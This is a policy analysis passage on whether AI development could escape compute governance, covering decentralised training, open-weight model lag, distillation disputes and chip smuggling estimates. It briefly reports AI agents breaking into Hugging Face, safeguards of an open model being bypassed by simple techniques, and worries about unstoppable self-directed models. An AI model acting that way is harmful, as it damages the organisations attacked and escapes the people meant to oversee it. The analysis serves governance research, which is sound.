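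Pluralis-8B is better evidence that a loosely organized group can complete a training run. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times, and the model's error stayed close to that of a comparison model trained in one place. However, the run used less than half as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a model with a trillion weights on the network Covenant AI had used to train Covenant-72B. Training the larger model would take about 14 times the compute if it used all its weights for every token and saw the same amount of text.

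### Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse

After pretraining, the initial training on text, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics or programming, and a program scores them. Training then makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. Machines can produce these attempts without communicating with each other, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old.

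In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this method on QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines, many owned by strangers, generated the attempts and used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. Prime Intellect kept the updating on its own trusted computers, so the training was only partly decentralised.

Prime Intellect reports that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, the model it was built on. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, and they can't tell whether dispersed training was the cause. Although Prime Intellect specialises in decentralised training, it trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, which suggests that a single cluster was still more practical.

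Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of AI development, so a growing share of the work may suit scattered machines. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* treats pure pretraining as the worst case for dispersal. A developer can avoid pretraining altogether by starting from an open-weight model.

### Catching up with the frontier

Epoch expects that slow connections won't limit decentralised training any time soon. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available methods for reducing traffic between computers. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, in 4-bit form, would cut its traffic another eightfold, allowing a model eight times as large. Developers normally increase training data in proportion to model size, so such a run would use about 64 times the compute. Epoch thinks that sending updates while the chips keep computing could add another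 factor of four. Together these changes would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still about 30 times less than the largest known frontier run. Developers haven't tested all these methods together at large scale, and some may not combine well.

Finding enough chips is harder. In December 2025 Epoch estimated that the largest decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. Decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking about fourfold a year. At those rates it would close in ln(1,000)/ln(4), or about 5.0 years, slightly less than the five and a half that Epoch gives.

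The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI bases its figure on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which would be only about 14-fold a year if it took five full years. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Epoch still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times Covenant-72B. But the forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that the largest pretraining runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would make the gap about 2,700-fold. The table assumes that frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year.

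| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 2,700-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 14-fold | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 10-fold | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 5-fold | Never | Never |

Recent growth looks more like the bottom row. Covenant-72B came out 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used about eight times the compute, or growth of about fivefold a year. Two runs are a small sample, and one very large project could change that rate.

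Epoch also doubts that growth of 20-fold a year can last, and uses two earlier networks to estimate a ceiling. One of these, Folding@home, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins and reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the amount used to train GPT-4 but about one twenty-fifth of that used for Grok 4. This conversion is rough because AI training is a very different kind of work from protein simulation, as Kryś and colleagues point out.

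The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for their computing, gives a higher ceiling than Folding@home. Epoch values the network's equipment at about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI would buy roughly a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Covenant AI's reward system resembles Bitcoin more than Folding@home, so the higher ceiling isn't absurd, but somebody would have to provide the money.

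Epoch concludes from these comparisons that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current trend could therefore last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8, so growth would have to slow well before the five years needed to catch up. If both trends held for five years, decentralised and frontier runs would both reach about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, around 500 times the Bitcoin-sized estimate. Cheaper chips would raise the limit by then, but hardly 500-fold. Epoch therefore thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

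Dispersed training runs can cross a fixed compute threshold without reaching the frontier. Covenant-72B is already above the EU's basic tier of 10^23 FLOP and used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. If the largest dispersed runs grow only fivefold a year from March 2026, they will pass 10^24 FLOP in under six months, the EU's top tier of 10^25 in about two years and California's threshold of 10^26 in a little over three. Rahman's simulation suggests that runs above the current thresholds are feasible on small dispersed clusters. However, the cost rises sharply with scale, and the results are extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

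### One operator or many

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, calls all training across dispersed computers decentralised and divides it into organisational and community-driven. Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish training by a single operator from training by a crowd of volunteers, because the two use much the same methods but pose different problems for an authority.

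Large companies distribute training mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. The biggest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach five gigawatts or more. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. According to Transformer, Microsoft has signed fibre-optic deals worth more than $10 billion to link its sites. Google DeepMind has trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing networks can provide. Training this way was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same kind of link.

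Dispersing training does little to help a known company escape control. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even if they combine several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever they installed the chips. Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about a lesser-known developer, which could split one training run among several cloud providers, none of which would see its full size. They call this compute structuring and think low-communication training methods have made it much more feasible.

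Decentralised training could leave an authority with nobody to regulate. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants coordinate directly, new machines replace any that drop out, and no company is in charge, so shutting down one participant would barely slow the training run. Kryś and colleagues also fear that nobody could switch off a finished model if a similar network ran it, which would matter most if the model were acting on its own or helping criminals.

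No project had achieved this fully when they wrote in 2025, and the later runs still had central points of control. Covenant AI relied on a validator to select contributions and on one company, Cloudflare, to store them. Pluralis Research, the start-up behind Pluralis-8B, admitted each machine through its own gatekeeper program and saved copies of the model during training. A government with power over those companies could have stopped either run. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, so these start-ups are also answerable to investors.

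Pluralis is working on a design in which no participant could ever extract the complete weights. This would make it harder for a participant to leave with a copy and alter it. But then an authority couldn't order any one participant to hand over or delete the model.

A strict limit on decentralised training might sacrifice its benefits. Hospitals, companies or individuals could help train a model without giving their private data to a large developer. Shared ownership could also keep a few companies or governments from controlling the most useful systems. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

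Low-communication methods let a training run use chips at separate sites, but they don't reduce the number of chips it needs. Large companies can also adopt any improvement the start-ups discover. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest owners of compute to keep their lead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

They think decentralised training would spread capabilities most if the companies that now release open-weight models stopped doing so. Until then, a group that wants a capable model can download one far more easily than it can recruit hundreds of strangers to train one.

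## How open and copied models spread capability

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a large training run without doing the training, and can publish a modified version, called a fork. Every fork is derived from a base model, the general-purpose model that a developer produces by pretraining.

### What people can do with downloaded weights

Many forks come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a model on its medical notes without sending the notes to another company. People also compress models to run on cheaper hardware, or connect them to software that lets them browse the web and test code.

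The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists several benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private and pay only for computing, and no company can alter or withdraw the model they rely on. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights.

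Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

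A company that keeps its weights closed can watch for misuse, block requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses all these powers over the copies other people download. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Simple techniques bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which published the results, sells closed models and benefits from the comparison. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

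### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that regrets publishing a model can take down its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it can't delete the copies on private drives. A file of about a terabyte is easy to keep.

Running the copies is cheap. AISI had several models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' listed prices, each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others.

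Some capable models can run on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. If a dangerous model ran on such a card, an authority would have to monitor home computers to stop people from using it.

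Deleting a model before publication doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett points out that developers make many copies during normal training, since many groups of chips hold the weights and the developer regularly saves the model's progress. A developer could secretly keep one. Even tamper-proof logs might not rule this out, because someone with access to the chips might be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals.

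A closed model could also be forked if someone stole its weights. If only a few people had the stolen weights, the police might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly prove that nobody had made another copy. A ban on open release therefore reduces the number of forks but doesn't guarantee that a dangerous model stays closed.

### How long open models take to catch up

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. In October 2025 it compared the dates on which closed and open-weight models first reached the same scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if any remaining difference was not statistically significant. The lag averaged 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3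 months.

That average covers a wide range. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months later, while Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as the best closed model at the time.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used a slightly different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model hadn't been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to outscore the closed one. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap was growing, because the method had changed and four months lies within the earlier confidence interval.

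The six-month figure may be closer to the truth. Open models trailed by eight points on average, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, gaining eight points takes about seven months.

In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, scored about where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulations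 had no active defenders, so they don't show how well either model would do against a well-protected company.

Analysts disagree about whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the era of agents, and they report that the time has halved from one era to the next. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) sees a steady gap of about six months and expects it to stay between six and nine.

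Both could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match a particular closed model, and closed developers may have released a better one by then. For example, when the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5, which scored nearly seven points more than Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index. Three eras are also very few for a trend, and the result depends on where one divides them.

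A lag of even a few months gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. In a controlled test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published repairs for six versions of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the repairs had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per version. A lag of several months is therefore more useful if software companies can deliver repairs within days.

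### What the averages miss

Epoch's index relies heavily on public benchmarks, and developers can train their models on those questions or close imitations of them. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some of this difference may arise because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. But if training on public tests explains most of the difference, the lag in everyday work may be even longer than the lag on private tests.

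The index also leaves out models that closed developers haven't released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. For a recent Anthropic model, they estimate a delay of about 114 days, or nearly four months. If open models trail released closed models by four months, a delay of that length would put them nearly eight months behind the end of the closed model's training. This matters for predicting what outsiders will soon be able to do, because the most advanced laboratory may already have a capability that nobody else has seen.

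How open models compare with closed ones varies by skill, which a single average doesn't show. On CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, higher than those of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Yet Epoch's broader cyber index put the same model at least six months behind. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models still hadn't matched OpenAI's o1 on a set of unusual programming tasks 11 months after its preview version was released. An authority worried about biological weapons would care about one narrow set of skills, which a general index might greatly overstate or understate.

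The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best model in Epoch's May data, released in April, scored about 159. That is a rise of 15 points in less than seven months, about twice the earlier pace, though the comparison is rough because Epoch sometimes revises old scores. If the pace has doubled, a model six months behind the frontier is now about 13 points below it instead of 7.

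### Cheaper training for the same capability

Someone who can't download a capable model may eventually be able to train one cheaply because of algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. These include better model designs, training data and ways to train a model after pretraining.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that imply a three- to fourfold reduction each year, including one from Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. A later Epoch AI analysis gives about sixfold a year, and Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold.

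The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The low ones mostly cover pretraining, and some rely on data that end in 2023. The 60-fold estimate is for how much less compute later developers need to match a capability once someone has demonstrated it. Those developers can copy methods that worked, train on the outputs of existing models and use newer techniques after pretraining. The analyst who calculated 60 considers 20 more likely and sees an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

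Epoch's estimates for individual models suggest how quickly open developers can economise. They are uncertain, especially for the two closed models.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
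| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of its compute, and slightly lower than GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of its compute. GPT-5 is probably the fairer comparison, because Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5 for a lower score. All four open models used less than 10^25 FLOP, so none would have entered the EU's top tier on training compute alone.

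Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows how long the requirement takes to fall below each threshold.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Years until it drops below 10^24 FLOP | Years until it drops below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 22.7 |
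| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The slowest rate may be realistic for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues re-examine an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their experiments and their survey of other research, improvements from that period account for less than a 100-times gain at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large training runs. If so, a group with a few hidden chips would benefit much less from algorithmic progress than the headline estimates suggest.

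This doesn't help much against a group that starts from an open-weight model or trains a small model on the outputs of a better one.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and better hardware. Each year, more people can therefore afford to run an old model that nobody can withdraw.

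### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. A developer asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can reproduce some of the stronger model's ability this way without access to its weights. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

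On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

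Lambert, who builds open models, thinks constant distillation probably explains much of how open developers keep up. But he expects it to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher model's answers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's success more simply to the company being very good at its work. Z.ai was founded in 2019 and began the GLM series in 2021, before ChatGPT.

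American companies and officials have an interest in attributing Chinese success to copying, while Chinese developers have an interest in attributing it to skill. Outsiders can't easily determine how much each contributed, because they can't inspect most of the training data.

The dispute matters to a central authority mainly because it affects what would happen if the leading laboratories stopped. If open developers depend on distillation, they would approach the leaders' level within months and then progress more slowly, because they would have no stronger model to learn from. If they depend mostly on their own research, they could overtake the leaders, and the authority would have to restrain them directly.

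Closed developers might lengthen the lag by restricting access to their strongest models, but they would lose customers. Anthropic's early restriction of Mythos Preview is a poor test of whether this would work, because the company was selling another advanced model, Fable 5, by the time Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

### The dependence on base models

Fine-tuning and distillation can change a base model a great deal, but somebody has to train that model first. Epoch puts the training compute for Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 2,000 of them would finish the run in about 12 weeks. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let an owner keep 16 H100s unregistered, and those would need about 29 years. Decentralised networks could also supply base models, but their largest finished run used about a tenth as much compute as the open models in the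 table above.

The authority could therefore leave the forkers alone and concentrate on the few companies that train strong base models. If it stopped those companies, people could still use and alter every model already released, but they would get no stronger models to build on. How well this would work depends on how much people can improve an old base model.

GLM-5.3 suggests that post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, may add a lot of capability to an open model. Z.ai said the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from February 2026. Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed, and AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open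 models would repeat it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3's abilities, Z.ai made much of that jump in about two months without a new base model.

This evidence is limited because AISI and Anthropic used different tests and an experienced company did the work. A small group with the same base model might achieve much less. The draft treaty would also forbid further training above 10^23 FLOP, which might have covered Z.ai's work, depending on how much compute it took. But a group that stayed below that limit could still improve a model over time, particularly through reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across machines in different places.

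Stopping new base models would therefore slow the spread of capability but not stop it, and it would work best before anyone releases a base model that further training could make catastrophic. Nobody knows how to tell in advance which model that will be. A developer might test a model, find it harmless and publish it, and a year later someone else might discover a better way to train it.

Companies can also reduce the supply of open models for their own reasons. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open models, but Epoch's data list Meta's newer Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through their makers' own interfaces. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, but by 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was assessing it as an open-weight model.

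Lambert wrote in February 2026 that all the open models attracting serious attention over the previous year had come from China. If an authority without China's support stopped American companies from publishing base models, most of the strongest ones would still be available. China's draft export controls would do little to change this because they exempt published models. As of August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open-weight models either.

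## Where the chips are and how many escape controls

Developers who move abroad, disperse their training or build new base models all need advanced chips, so an authority that knew where nearly all the chips were could notice most attempts to escape. The best evidence on whether governments can track chips comes from American export controls. The United States has used them since October 2022 to try to keep the most advanced chips out of China, but smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand there.

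### Who makes the chips

The main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, a piece of silicon that does the calculations, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells.

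Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, because they could start at a few factories. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so small workshops are unlikely to replace those factories soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also advise governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. They add that export controls can simplify an agreement, because fewer governments need to join if fewer countries have many chips.

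### Who has them

In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (Cottier 2026, *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*). The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*).

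A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, although the chips are spread across many buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks data centers with satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44% of global AI compute. The other 56% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI may not have studied those buildings yet. An authority would also have to look beyond the leading AI developers, because Epoch AI finds that other companies use much of the world's compute.

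*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues believe these shares are broadly representative.

On these figures, an authority that the United States and China both supported could reach most of the world's compute through two governments and a few companies. A unilateral export control is harder to enforce because it must work without help from the country that wants the chips.

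### Estimates of smuggling

The United States tightened its controls in October 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Each restriction gave smugglers more reason to supply the Chinese market.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would have been about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. CNAS simulated many possible outcomes, basing plausible numbers of smugglers and order sizes on press reports. As a rough check, it also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. These implied a stock of about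 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls the listings data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legal buyers, and gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each probably sells, and gives about 700,000. The combined figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and, on a newer count that puts the world total above 20 million, about 3% of the world's.

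The table compares these estimates with one from the newsletter ChinaTalk. CNAS's figure in the table is lower than its estimate of 140,000 chips because many of those chips were older and slower than the H100.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
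| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's model.

All of these estimates depend on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Suppose 200,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases reached China. If investigators and reporters have noticed 80% of all smuggling, the total is 250,000. If they have noticed 25%, it is 800,000, and if only 10%, it is 2 million. Epoch uses a median of 25%, partly because authorities detect about that share of tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured whether smuggled chips are easier or harder to trace than unpaid tax.

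### Prosecutions

Epoch AI's list of known cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of it. In the larger one, the US Department of Justice indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and arrested one of its executives. Prosecutors allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the others did too.

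The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and rests on press reports. According to Bloomberg, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents but allows that none of them may have gone to China.

The other cases are much smaller. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. The American case against the company Hao Global, which involved 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, led to a plea deal. It is the only plea deal Epoch mentions and covers 0.6% of the computing capacity on the list. Most of what the public knows about chip smuggling therefore comes from allegations that no court has tested.

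The prosecutions also came after many of the chips had gone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, was spending about $55 million a year on enforcement when CNAS wrote. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million. Epoch thinks the break-up of several large operations may since have reduced the flow of chips. The record up to 2025 reflects enforcement by a thinly funded agency, and a better-funded one would presumably catch more.

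### Legal purchases and rentals

Legal US chip exports to China could matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would be four or five times Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025.

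Sales on that scale looked unlikely, partly because of China's own policy. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. A company that obeys both rules can't use the chips anywhere. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

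Chinese companies can still rent advanced chips in other countries. American rules generally allow this, with restrictions on who the customer is and what the chips are used for, so the smuggling estimates leave it out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no rule caps how much Chinese customers may rent, even of Nvidia's newest chips. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the amount, and the companies apparently don't report it to the American government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore recommends requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

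The amount could be large. In Epoch AI's list of data centres, one at Nusajaya, in Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, more than any Chinese site. The list doesn't include the data centre's user, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

Rented chips would be less of a problem for a common authority than smuggled ones, because they stay in a building that officials can find, and the host government can order the owner to cut off a customer. This works only if the owner knows who the customer is and the host government supports the authority.

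### What a leak could train

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer used 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total would be

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is more than three times California's threshold and about 70% of the compute for Grok 4, the largest known training run. By CNAS's median estimate, smugglers took about this many H100-equivalents to China in 2024 alone.

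Smaller leaks matter too if the limit is low. The table uses the same assumptions to show how many chips a developer would need for runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Share of the 660,000 that smugglers may have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' ban begins | 10^24 | 290 | 0.04% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,700 | 0.3% |
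| California's threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 22% |

The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea deal could have supplied the compute for Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, in about 95 days. If an agency had lost track of 1% of the world's chips in December 2025, it would have been missing 157,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Grok 4 needed. An agency can therefore account for nearly every chip and still fail to enforce a strict ban.

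These figures overstate what any one evader could do, because smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. Chinese sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and the largest single-customer order CNAS describes was for 2,400. Many buyers probably run existing models and don't plan to train a large one. Someone who wanted to train a model across their chips would have to persuade hundreds of owners and accept some loss of efficiency.

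Bringing the chips together would make them easier to find. xAI's first Colossus needed about 300 megawatts when it had 200,000 chips, so 100,000 chips would need roughly 150 megawatts, the amount used by 125,000 households. A private group would struggle to hide a building like that, but a government could more easily explain it as an ordinary data centre, and satellite images wouldn't show whether the chips inside had arrived legally.

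### China's own chips

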